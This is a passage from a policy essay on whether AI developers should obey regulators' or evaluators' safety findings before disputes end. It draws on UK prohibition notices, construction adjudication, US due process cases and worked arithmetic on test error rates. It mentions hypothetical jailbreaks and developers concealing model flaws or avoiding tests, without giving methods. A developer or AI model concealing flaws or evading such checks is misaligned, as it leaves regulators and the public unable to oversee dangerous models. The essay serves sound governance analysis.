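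The low appeal rate shows that most employers preferred complying to appealing. This is unsurprising if the remedy is cheap, since an employer who can fit a guard in an afternoon has little reason to spend months proving that the press was safe without one. CMS Law-Now's *Supreme Court upholds decision to allow subsequent evidence to challenge prohibition notice* (2018) claims that many employers used to decide against appealing even unjust notices. CMS is a law firm that could earn money from more appeals, but its claim is consistent with employers' incentives.

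Delay also discourages employers from appealing. In the Employment Tribunals case *Clancy Docwra Limited v Health and Safety Executive*, an inspector banned work in unsupported excavations at a site in Lincolnshire in June 2022. The tribunal heard the appeal in May 2023 and cancelled the notice, probably too late to be of much use to the people digging. Employers can also wait a long time and lose. In *Nemein Limited v Health and Safety Executive*, which began in 2020, an employment tribunal held an eight-day hearing in August and September 2021 and then affirmed notices covering nickel plating and anodising.

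HSE could estimate its error rate much better by having independent experts examine a random sample of the activities its inspectors stop, whether or not the employers complain. The same would be true of a regulator that restricted AI models, since developers may also find a quick fix easier than an appeal.

### Later tests of an AI model

No court has applied the Chevron ruling to an AI model, but a similar dispute could easily arise. Suppose a regulator takes a chatbot offline on 1 March because an evaluator has obtained what look like working instructions for a nerve agent. In June, chemists show that the instructions could never have worked. On Conner's approach the order would stand because the regulator acted reasonably in March, but on the Supreme Court's approach it would be cancelled unless other evidence showed that the chatbot was dangerous.

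The Supreme Court's approach seems better here too, because otherwise a developer might have to weaken a useful model to fix a fault the model never had. Later tests could also support the regulator, for example if a new jailbreak showed the March version was more dangerous than anyone had realised.

However, the later tests would have to be of the version that was available in March. A new filter added in April might make the chatbot safe, but it would not show that the regulator had been wrong. The panel that the inspector hit with an axe shows how easily a dispute can become impossible to resolve. If the developer has overwritten the March version, nobody can retest it. Keeping the model's weights may not be enough, because the safeguards may include separate classifiers and settings that the developer changes more often.

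It is also harder to prove that a model is safe than that a steel panel is strong. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2% of attempts. If the developer makes 50 independent attempts, there is a 36% chance that all of them will fail. The developer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Failing to reproduce a finding is therefore weak evidence against it unless the developer has used the evaluator's exact method and made enough attempts.

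Chevron could also rely on a British Standard that defined how strong the metal had to be. AI developers and regulators have no equivalent standard for dangerous capabilities. A tribunal following the Chevron approach could consider Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, for example, but it would have to decide for itself how much weight to give it.

Later tests would not disprove some findings, because those findings concern the developer's evidence and not the model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is an example. If a law allowed an order based on such a finding, a convincing safety test six months later would be a good reason to lift the order, but it would not show that the original finding was wrong.

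## Construction adjudication: decisions that bind until a court decides otherwise

In the British construction industry, private experts as well as public safety inspectors can make decisions that a company must obey before anyone checks them. Since 1998, either side of most British building contracts has had the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who is supposed to decide it within 28 days. A party ordered to pay must do so promptly, even if the adjudicator made a mistake, but can then ask a court or arbitrator to decide the whole dispute afresh.

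### A decision in 28 days

Builders usually work before they are paid, so in effect they lend money to their customers. *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment about a similar system, describes how a customer that disputes a bill can keep the money while the argument continues, which puts pressure on the builder to settle for less. A builder in financial trouble may be unable to afford the proceedings that would prove it right.

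In the 1970s, standard subcontracts started to provide for an adjudicator, whose decision on a payment dispute would stand until an arbitrator could settle the dispute, according to i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law*. Parliament made adjudication a legal right in the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996. If a contract lacks the adjudication terms that the Act requires, the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supplies them.

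Section 108 of the Act, *Right to refer disputes to adjudication* (2006), sets the timetable. If a subcontractor gives notice on 1 March that it is taking a claim to adjudication, the contract must include a timetable designed to get an adjudicator appointed and the dispute referred by 8 March. If the dispute is referred that day, the decision is due by 5 April, or by 19 April if the subcontractor agrees to an extension. Both sides can agree to a longer one.

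In practice, adjudication often takes longer than 28 days. In a King's College London survey of practitioners (Nazzini and Godhe, *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*), only 16% said cases typically took 28 days or less, while 48% said 29 to 42 days, which is still very fast for a construction dispute.

The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. Under one widely used set of rules, the later court or arbitrator can decide the case "as if no adjudication had taken place", so the loser gets a full rehearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a court could cancel an emergency order only if it found the order unlawful.

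### Why courts enforce decisions they have not checked

The 1996 Act would have achieved little if losers could delay payment by disputing the decision. According to isurv's *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v Morrison Construction Ltd*, the 1999 case was the first in which a court could consider this problem. Morrison, which had lost the adjudication, argued that the adjudicator had breached natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure. It also gave notice of arbitration and asked the court to pause Macob's claim in the meantime.

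The judge, Mr Justice Dyson, enforced the decision anyway. Fenwick Elliott's *Macob Civil Engineering v Morrison Construction Limited* summarises the ruling as making adjudicators' decisions enforceable despite errors or procedural unfairness. Dyson reasoned that Parliament had kept litigation and arbitration but added "an intervening provisional stage" before them. If a party could avoid this stage by claiming that the adjudicator had gone wrong, almost every loser would do so, and builders would again have to wait for their money.

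The next year, in 2000, the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided a harder case, *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd*, in which everyone in court accepted that the adjudicator had made a mistake. Bouygues, the main contractor, had dismissed its mechanical subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen. Each claimed money from the other, and the adjudicator, William Gard, calculated the balance.

| Gard's calculation | Amount |
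|---|---|
| Value of the contract work | £7,240,000 |
| Damages owed to Bouygues | −£647,000 |
| Extra work and damages owed to Dahl-Jensen | +£387,000 |
| Money Bouygues had already paid | −£6,772,000 |
| Balance for Bouygues to pay | £208,000 |

The contract let Bouygues hold back 5% of the price until a date that had not yet arrived, but Gard forgot to subtract the 5%. Bouygues' solicitors calculated that, with it subtracted, Dahl-Jensen owed Bouygues £141,000. Gard had reserved the right to correct accidental slips, but he replied that the figures reflected his intention and refused to change them.

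The Court of Appeal held that Gard's decision was still binding. It applied a rule from cases about expert valuers, under which a decision binds if the expert "answered the right question in the wrong way" but has no effect if the expert answered the wrong question. Lord Justice Buxton contrasted Gard's mistake with that of an accountant who is asked to value one parcel of shares and values another. Both companies had asked Gard how much one owed the other, and he had answered that question. Bouygues argued that he had also decided to release the 5% early, which nobody had asked him to do, but the court found that he had overlooked the 5%.

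A court that corrected obvious mistakes would first have to decide which mistakes were obvious. Losing companies would soon present disputed valuations as simple errors, and enforcement hearings would turn into the long trials that adjudication was meant to postpone. Leaving this mistake uncorrected still seems harsh, because it was obvious and the correct calculation would have reversed the result.

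A customer may even have to pay a builder's bill before it can get a hearing on the right amount. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 63% of respondents named "smash-and-grab" claims among the most common. In such a claim, a builder seeks the full sum it asked for because the customer did not send a valid notice disputing it in time. The customer can ask an adjudicator to decide what the work was worth, but must first pay the sum already due. Nazzini and Godhe describe a case in which a company wanted an exception because the validity of its notice was genuinely in dispute. The court refused, partly because an exception could unfairly favour the company disputing the bill.

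### When a court will refuse

A court will not enforce a decision that the adjudicator had no power to make, such as an answer to the wrong question or a ruling on a dispute that the Act does not cover. In one recent case, the party that lost the adjudication argued that the work was outside "England" for the purposes of the Act because it took place in a tidal river. The court rejected the argument, but it was the kind that can prevent enforcement, since it concerned the adjudicator's authority and not the merits of the decision.

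Serious unfairness is now also a defence, although the Macob ruling seemed to leave no room for it. A court could refuse to enforce a decision on this ground if the adjudicator relied on a document that only one side had seen. Judges are wary of companies that present ordinary disagreements as unfairness. In a December 2025 judgment summarised in Ciarb's *Adjudication Case Law Update 2026* (2026), the court described "a losing party combing through the adjudicator's reasons" for points to challenge. It stressed that the adjudicator's task was to find an interim solution, not to act as a judge.

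The third exception applies when the company receiving the money may be unable to repay it. Dahl-Jensen was already in liquidation when the adjudication began. If Bouygues had paid the £208,000, the liquidator would have shared it among Dahl-Jensen's creditors. Bouygues could then have won the later case and still recovered very little. If creditors received 10p in the pound, for example, Bouygues would have got back £20,800.

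Lord Justice Chadwick thought this was a "compelling reason" to refuse immediate judgment, because insolvency law requires the two companies' claims to be set against each other. Bouygues had not raised the point in time, so the court dismissed its appeal but granted a stay, which meant Bouygues did not have to pay at once.

Later cases have clarified when an insolvent company can get a decision enforced. According to Nazzini and Godhe, it can do so if the other side's competing claim has no substance, or if that claim is undisputed, in which case the company receives only the balance. It must provide security in either case. The rule that companies must pay first therefore depends heavily on whether they can get the money back.

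### The Persero case and the cost of slow enforcement

A contract can create the same duty to comply without a statute, but that duty is much less useful if nobody can enforce it quickly. In 2006 the Indonesian gas company PGN hired CRW, a group of three Indonesian companies, to build a pipeline from South Sumatra to West Java. Their contract used a standard form from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. Under the contract, disputes went to a dispute adjudication board. Both sides had to comply promptly with the board's decisions, which were binding until a settlement or an arbitration changed them.

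In November 2008 the board decided that PGN owed CRW about US$17.3 million. PGN gave notice that it disagreed, as the contract allowed, and did not pay. CRW went to arbitration in Singapore and asked only for an order that PGN pay. CRW won in 2009, but a judge set the award aside and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2011. The court held that the arbitrators should have considered whether PGN owed the money before making a final award.

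The court suggested that arbitrators could instead order payment through an interim award and then examine the board's decision. CRW started a second arbitration on that basis and obtained an interim award in May 2013. PGN challenged this award too. Singapore law makes arbitral awards final, and PGN argued that an order to pay could not be final if the same arbitrators might later decide that PGN owed less.

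In 2015 a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It held that the interim award finally settled whether PGN had to pay while the dispute continued, but not how much PGN owed in the end. A later ruling on the amount owed could require CRW to return money, but PGN should still have paid in the meantime.

The majority also disagreed with the court's own 2011 ruling and concluded that arbitrators may order compliance without considering the merits if compliance is the only issue before them. Judge Chan Sek Keong dissented. In his view, the contract did not allow arbitrators to order payment before they had decided whether the board was right. He also thought a court could not enforce the interim award like a judgment, because the award was only provisional.

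By the time of the 2015 judgment, the arbitrators had rejected two of the nine parts of CRW's claim. The majority still upheld the order for the full amount, because the arbitrators had not finished working out the final balance. This extends the reasoning in the Bouygues case, since arbitrators had now ruled that part of the original decision was wrong. CRW, meanwhile, was asking the arbitrators for more than the board had awarded.

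The majority's reasoning is persuasive, because a promise to pay promptly means little if the party that made it can refuse to pay until the final ruling. But PGN still had not paid six and a half years after the board's decision. In Britain, a builder can go straight to a specialist court to enforce a decision. Lal's *Report on adjudication reveals growing popularity but also demand for change* quotes Lord Justice Coulson as saying he knows of no other compulsory system that combines an expert decision within 28 days with enforcement by a specialist court.

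### How often companies challenge a decision

Nazzini and Godhe sent out two questionnaires between May and July 2024. Ten bodies that nominate adjudicators answered the first and reported 2,264 disputes in the year to April 2024, the most on record. The second went to people who work in adjudication, and 166 replied. About 45% of them were mainly quantity surveyors, who calculate building costs, and 24% were solicitors in private practice.

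Of those who answered the question about later proceedings, 52% said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year, 18% said that fewer than 5% had, and 13% did not know. The result was similar in the 2022 survey, where 67% answered either none or below 5%, according to Macfarlanes' *Construction adjudications*. That survey drew on 257 individuals, according to King's College London's *New report provides snapshot of UK construction adjudication*.

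These figures suggest that most losers accept the decision, but they don't show what share of decisions are later reopened. The researchers found respondents through professional networks, former students and social media, so the sample was not random. Most respondents had taken part in five cases or fewer that year. Suppose ten people had two cases each, none of which were reopened, and an eleventh had 100 cases, of which 10 were reopened. Then 91% of respondents would report no later proceedings, although about 8% of the disputes had led to them. Some losers may also have started proceedings after the survey closed.

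Nazzini and Godhe studied 219 reported enforcement judgments given since October 2011 by the Technology and Construction Court, the specialist court in England and Wales. The court fully enforced the adjudicator's decision in 169 of them (77%), enforced it in part in seven and refused to enforce it in 43. The defence that the adjudicator lacked authority succeeded in 32 cases, and the defence that the procedure was unfair succeeded in 20. Both defences succeeded in 10 of these cases.

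That is roughly 17 judgments a year, in an industry that now sends more than 2,000 disputes a year to adjudication. The number of enforcement claims is higher, because many settle before judgment, the court passes smaller ones to a county court, and some judgments go unreported. The refusal rate of about one in five probably overstates how often adjudicators exceed their powers or act unfairly, since a company with no defence has little reason to contest enforcement.

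None of this measures how often adjudicators reach the right answer. Gard's decision would count as a success in the enforcement figures, although it was wrong by about £349,000. Losers may also decide that a rehearing isn't worth the cost. Claims were most often for between £125,000 and £500,000, and a long trial could cost much of that. Lal also reports that a quarter of respondents to a King's survey suspected adjudicators of bias.

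### Would the same rule work for an AI evaluator?

Like adjudicators, METR and other AI evaluators are private experts, but their job is to look for problems and report what they find. An adjudicator decides a dispute that someone else has brought, after hearing both sides. If an evaluator's report were binding, the evaluator would be ruling on its own evidence. An independent expert who heard both METR and OpenAI and decided within 28 days what OpenAI had to do for now would be closer to an adjudicator. The FRONTIER Act similarly divides these two jobs between IVOs and the Secretary of Commerce.

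The Persero board's conduct shows, on a small scale, the risk of mixing these roles. CRW's representative admitted that the board had prepared his witness statement for the arbitration. The arbitrators found no proof of bad faith or collusion, but they said drafting a statement for one side "may not have been advisable". An evaluator that accused a developer and then ruled on the accusation would face much stronger suspicion.

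Adjudication is also slower than it first appears. The loser has to act before a full trial, but only once the adjudicator has heard the dispute and decided it. That could work well for a dispute like the one over GAO's chatbot tests, which had already lasted for months. It would be too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak that gave people working instructions for a weapon. A regulator would need the power to impose a restriction in the first few days, and an adjudicator could then decide whether it should continue.

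The comparison is weakest when a decision turns out to be wrong. If Dahl-Jensen had been solvent, Bouygues could have paid £208,000 and later recovered it with interest. Lost customers, months without a service and injuries from a dangerous model are much harder to remedy, although a compensation fund could cover some of the financial losses.

This also makes the insolvency exception hard to apply to AI safety orders. An English court can suspend a payment when repayment is doubtful, and the harm from waiting is mostly financial. Suspending a safety order because the developer could never recover its losses might leave the public exposed to a dangerous model.

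The rule on wrong answers would also need changing. Suppose an evaluator reports that attacks on a model succeed 57% of the time, and everyone later agrees that the true figure is 5.7%. Under the Bouygues rule, an order based on the report would stand until a court had decided the whole dispute. Users could lose the model for months because of an error that nobody disputes, which seems hard to justify. A sensible version for AI would keep the order in force while the error was in dispute, but require a prompt review once both sides agreed there was an error.

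The "right question" may also be difficult to define. An evaluator hired to test safeguards against chemical weapons would clearly exceed its task if it ordered a shutdown over hacking. But if its task were to decide whether a model was "safe", almost any conclusion would fall within it, and the rule would give the developer very little protection. In construction disputes, the contract and the list of claims set the limits.

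Construction companies also have a reason to tolerate rough decisions, because the same company can benefit from the system in one dispute and lose in the next. Bouygues brought its own claim against Dahl-Jensen in the same adjudication. An AI developer would nearly always be the party being restricted, so it would have less reason to support a system that sometimes got things wrong.

The public is not a party to a building contract, and usually has little at stake in whether £208,000 goes to the contractor or the subcontractor. With AI, the people who might be harmed by a model or lose access to it are mostly outsiders. The two sides in an adjudicated dispute can end it by agreement, but a developer and an evaluator should not be free to bargain away a finding that affects everyone else. Even in construction, the Act excludes work for people who live in the property, as Cummins (1998) notes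 in *Caroline Cummins on a new statutory right to adjudicate*.

Adjudication is a more useful model for private agreements between AI companies and evaluators, such as the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing. The Persero case suggests that these contracts should state that the duty to pause does not depend on whether the finding is correct, and should name a court or tribunal that can enforce the pause within days. Without such terms, a developer could dispute its duty to pause until the AI model was obsolete.

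## Should a developer have to act first? The arguments and the arithmetic

Mistakes about AI models are harder to reverse than a mistaken payment between builders. Whether a developer should have to act first therefore depends on how likely the finding is to be correct, and on how much harm would come from acting on a wrong finding or failing to act on a correct one.

### A rule for acting before the dispute ends

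One way to decide is to compare the harm a restriction would probably prevent with what the restriction costs. An authority should act before the dispute ends if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the finding is right
- *H* is the harm to expect during the dispute if the finding is right and nobody restricts the model
- *e* is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent
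- *C* is the cost of the restriction over the same period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, the harm would be $100 million, and an order would prevent half of it. The order would prevent $15 million of harm on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

*H* covers only the harm expected while the dispute lasts, which can be much smaller than the catastrophe people have in mind. If a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss during a 45-day dispute, *H* would be $10 million. Even a one in 10,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that cost $10 trillion would make *H* $1 billion. People who disagree about acting first often disagree about *H*. Testing the model won't settle that disagreement, because *H* also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how competent they are.

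The value of *e* is low if attackers can get the same help from another model, because removing one model then prevents little harm. This was Anthropic's main objection to the June order. If Anthropic was right, *e* was close to zero, and the order would have failed this test even if Amazon's finding was completely accurate. Restricting every model with the same weakness would raise *e* but also *C*. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

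### How much a positive test shows

The chance that a finding is right depends on both how common dangerous models are and how good the test is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models on this test, and then on a second, independent test that is equally accurate.

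| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| First test positive | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests positive | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |

A test that sounds 90% accurate is wrong about most of the models it flags, because safe models are so much more common. With *p* at 27%, the harm a restriction would prevent if the finding were right (*e* × *H*) must be more than about 3.7 times its cost. After a second positive result, that harm only has to be more than about 1.15 times the cost.

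A positive result is much more likely to mean danger if the authority already had a reason to suspect the model. If 20% of the models it tested were dangerous, a model with one positive result would have an 82% chance of being dangerous. An alarming result from a routine test of every new model is therefore less likely to indicate danger than the same result from a model that has already misbehaved.

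A quick second test can be very useful when *p* starts low. In the example, it would clear about 47 of the 49 safe models that the first test flagged, but also about two of the 18 dangerous ones. If the second test takes three days, it also adds three days of exposure. That delay is worth accepting if attackers would need months to exploit the weakness, but not if they are already using it.

All this assumes that the two tests make their errors independently. Suppose instead that both evaluators use the same automated grader, which mistakes harmless chemistry for weapons advice, and that this flaw caused 80% of the first test's false alarms. The second test will repeat those errors, so about 40 safe models will fail both tests instead of two or three. Only 29% of the models that fail both will then be dangerous, which means the second test will have added almost nothing.

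A second evaluator that reruns the first one's prompts can confirm that the first reported its results honestly, but not that the prompts measured anything dangerous. To check whether they did, it needs different tasks, different graders and preferably different people. Evaluators themselves doubt how far their results apply outside the test setting, so an authority should be wary of treating agreement between similar tests as strong proof.

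Evaluators may also accept more false alarms on purpose. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains that tests for dangerous capabilities are usually easier than the real task, because nobody can ask volunteers to build and release a weapon. A developer might therefore leave a safety margin by responding once a model gets near the danger level. This is sensible if the response is to prepare better safeguards, but if the response is to withdraw the model, the developer will withdraw more models that could not yet do serious harm.

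Tests can be wrong in both directions. The primer notes that a model that seems harmless may show a dangerous ability when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. A model may also seem dangerous only because it memorised similar test questions. Better testing reduces both errors, but an authority that needs an answer this week must use the tests it has.

### What belongs in the cost

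*C* includes both the developer's lost revenue and the losses to users, some of whom use the model to protect other people. The June order cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The harm from any attack they would have prevented during those two weeks is also part of *C*.

Leaving out this protection can make an order look much better than it is. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and ordinary users $100 million and, if the finding is right, prevents 60% of the harm. With *p* at 27%, the suspension is worthwhile if *H* is above about $620 million. If defenders would also have used the model to prevent $50 million in damage from attacks, the threshold rises to about $930 million.

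It is easy to count the same effect twice here. Attackers switching to a rival model lowers *e*, and defenders losing their best tool raises *C*. If Anthropic's account is right, both happened in June, and each separately weakens the case for the order.

A narrower measure can pass the test when a full suspension fails it. Suppose *p* is 27% and *H* is $200 million. Taking the model offline would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $100 million, while blocking one category of request would prevent 70% and cost $10 million. The full suspension would prevent about $49 million of harm on average, less than it costs. The narrow block would prevent about $38 million, nearly four times what it costs.

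Even when a full suspension passes the test, the authority should compare it with the next best option. In this example, the suspension costs $90 million more than the narrow block and prevents another 20% of the harm. It is worth the extra cost only if *H* exceeds about $1.7 billion.

Nobody will know these quantities precisely in the first few hours, but the rule is still useful because officials have to state their assumptions to apply it. An official who says a jailbreak is "too dangerous" could mean that it certainly works, that many people would use it, or that one attack would be terrible, and a developer would have to answer each claim differently.

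### The case for acting first

Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, cannot be undone. This can make *H* very large in the formula, so even a doubtful finding can justify a restriction. The argument is strongest for biological weapons and weakest for harms that build up slowly, which officials can still stop after a short hearing.

The developer also controls much of the evidence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that outside audits often depend on data and computing power that private companies manage. If an authority must prove its case before any restriction takes effect, it has to rely on evidence held by its opponent. Cruise's regulators, for example, waited ten days for the full video of a collision while the company's cars were still carrying passengers. If the restriction comes first, a developer that wants its model back has a reason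 to hand over logs and test results quickly.

Hatheway also argues that a model review is not meaningful oversight if it has no consequences. That is a good reason to give some findings legal force, but it does not show that the consequences must come before the developer has had a chance to reply.

A developer that can keep selling its model until a hearing ends also gains from prolonging the hearing. If the model earns $5 million a day, a 60-day delay is worth $300 million, enough to cover very large legal fees. Acting first removes this incentive but gives the authority a similar one. An official whose order is already in force has little reason to hurry, and may prefer not to risk a ruling that the order was a mistake. So an act-first rule needs a deadline for the official, just as a hearing-first rule needs one for the developer.

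Several proposals already described take this position. Lieu and Moran want Homeland Security to be able to shut down a model after a dangerous incident, and Alaga and Schuett wanted a failed test to trigger a pause automatically. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a related idea, the "if-then commitment". Under such a commitment, a developer or regulator decides in advance that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that deployment will wait until they are.

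Deciding in advance helps because people settle the consequences before they know whose model will fail. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who thinks they are decades away can accept the same commitment, since the sceptic expects it to require little of developers. But the developer can still dispute whether its model has the capability or whether its safeguards are good enough. Unless the commitment assigns that decision to someone, the developer will probably make it.

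### The case for a hearing first

Officials sometimes make mistakes that the developer could quickly correct. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and declared that military contractors could not do business with it. In a later memo, his department argued mainly that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

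In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the department had deployed it. Each new version also had to pass the department's own tests. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding, but the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued.

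The case also illustrates the fear of political misuse. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that the department had kept negotiating for a contract after calling the company a threat, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a related order. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that two of the three judges held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Even judges who had studied the dispute disagreed about the motive. An official with a political motive for suspending a model could probably find a safety reason too, since testers can jailbreak every model.

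This makes unequal treatment hard to detect. A regulator could suspend one company's model and ignore the same weakness in a rival's, and each decision would look reasonable on its own. At a hearing, the developer can ask why officials singled it out. Officials may have a good answer, such as the official's claim in June that no other model matched Mythos, but they would have to give it, and the developer could challenge it.

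Holding a hearing first does not remove these dangers. A hearing may offer little protection if the official who wants the order runs it, and a biased official can misuse a slow procedure too. The main advantage of a prior hearing is that it can reveal mistakes before anyone has lost the model. Thierer predicts that officials would misuse emergency powers more often than they would use them well. This supports tight limits on those powers, but it does not help with the rare case in which waiting a week would be disastrous.

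### Whether developers would still report problems

Developers find many of their own models' faults, so a rule that punishes disclosure could leave regulators knowing less. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, makes this argument in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. He says the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear a report would automatically lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

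The size of this effect depends on the alternatives to reporting. Suppose a company finds a flaw, and reporting it will bring a suspension that costs $50 million. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the flaw, and the company will then face the same suspension plus a fine for concealment. If the company considers only money, it will report only if the fine is above $200 million.

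A milder response to voluntary reports could work better than a huge fine. If a company that reports promptly faces only a narrow block costing $5 million, it does better by reporting even without a fine, because keeping quiet costs it $10 million on average. The authority would still need the power to suspend a model when the reported flaw was too dangerous for a narrow block. But companies would have less to fear from reporting other flaws if they expected a proportionate response.

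Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. Manufacturers often discover defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so a recall system has to encourage them to disclose and correct faults while threatening those that do nothing. Buie-Moltz notes that the comparison is limited because a manufacturer can usually identify and replace a faulty car part, whereas an AI system's behaviour can change with its instructions and surroundings. A developer may therefore honestly not know whether it has found a serious defect or an oddity of one test.

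Penalties for concealment also don't stop a company from avoiding tests that might reveal problems. A law can require certain tests, but legislators cannot list every experiment an engineer might try. The risk that companies will avoid testing is a stronger objection to automatic shutdowns than the risk that they will hide results, because investigators may later find hidden results.

### Letting only a public authority's narrow order bind at once

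A middle position is that an evaluator's finding should not bind a developer by itself, but a public authority should be able to turn it into a narrow order that takes effect immediately. Anthropic's proposals come close to this.

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's models, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have power to block or deter the deployment of unacceptably dangerous models. He compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. He wanted the power to cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate these dangers. The government would act in light of a third party's assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

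Anthropic's objections to the June order are consistent with this, because the order had none of these protections. Amodei did not say in the essay whether a developer should have to comply while disputing the assessment. Anthropic (2026) took up that question in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of options for legislators published with the essay. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency might get a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

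Under Anthropic's provisional remedy, the agency has to go to court, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer has to ask for a hearing. The difference matters most when a developer is small or wants to stay on good terms with its regulator. If neither side did anything, the provisional remedy would end because no court had upheld it.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency should act only on specific, listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. A violation could be a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluator, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. Including too little time or access helps address the developer's control of evidence, because a company could not defeat the system by giving its evaluator four days to do a month's work.

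In June, however, the list would have delayed the agency. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and would not have counted as an independent evaluator, so the agency would have had to wait for a qualified one to repeat the work. That might have taken only a few days, and it would have supplied the second test that the arithmetic supports. But if a flaw was already helping attackers, an agency that could not use its own judgement might have to wait while they exploited it.

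OpenAI's weaker proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let the evaluator block a deployment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls this difference sharp. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic would accept more government power than OpenAI, but it also left legislators free to start with something lighter.

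The main argument against making private findings directly binding is that developers would have even more reason to hire lenient evaluators. Penalties may not prevent this. Scholl notes that the penalties credit rating agencies faced before 2008 were years away and too small to threaten their survival. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning evaluators in high-stakes cases, which would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl points out that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private evaluators improve their tests.

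A public authority has different weaknesses, including political pressure and a shortage of experts. But it can ask for a second test, compare several companies' models, and consider the people who depend on the model. Those things determine *p*, *e* and *C*, and an evaluator hired to look for jailbreaks in one model may know little about most of them. The middle view therefore fits the arithmetic best, provided the authority chooses the narrowest order that works.

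### What the US Constitution requires before a hearing

The Constitution bars American governments from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Due process usually means notice and some chance to respond before the loss, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for dangerous goods.

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse so that they could destroy it, saying it had rotted. The company refused because no court had decided that the poultry was bad. It also argued that there was no emergency, since the poultry would keep for three months in the freezer. The Court upheld the city's power to seize and destroy the food without a hearing. It reasoned that someone might sell the food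 in the meantime, and that guarding it would be expensive and might fail.

The Court's decision depended on the owner's right to sue the inspectors afterwards for the value of the poultry. Their finding did not bind the owner, and they would have to prove to a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat. So the city could act first, but its officials carried the risk of being wrong.

The inspectors had also stopped the company's entire business until it gave up the barrels, although the rest of its food was sound. The Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point, so the remark was not part of the Court's decision. A developer that loses a whole model because of one flaw would have a similar complaint.

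Courts now usually apply a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It told him why, considered his written reply and stopped his benefits. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to a full hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra procedure would reduce it
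- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost, partly because he had already seen the reasons and answered them, and would receive back pay if he later won. The Court also thought that written medical reports raised fewer questions of honesty than other kinds of evidence, so a live hearing would add less. It accepted that waiting more than a year for a final decision could be a hardship. Justice Brennan's dissent said that the Eldridges lost their home and furniture as a result and had to sleep in one bed.

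The three factors resemble the parts of the decision rule. The private interest is much of *C*, the risk of a mistake is the chance that the finding is wrong, and the government's interest includes the harm it hopes to prevent. But a court applying *Mathews* decides what procedure the government owed the company before making an order, not whether the order is worth its cost.

### Applying the test to a suspended model

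A suspended developer would have a stronger interest than Eldridge in one respect, because he could recover every missed payment, while a developer under the FRONTIER Act could not recover its lost sales. The Chicago warehouse also had a remedy that the developer would lack, since it could sue for the value of its poultry. A large developer could probably survive a six-week suspension, but a small one with a single product might not.

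Judges may give little weight to a company's financial losses when officials cite national security. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the case continued. The court weighed interference with military purchasing during a war against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A public suspension would also affect users and defenders, so the harm would be harder to call contained.

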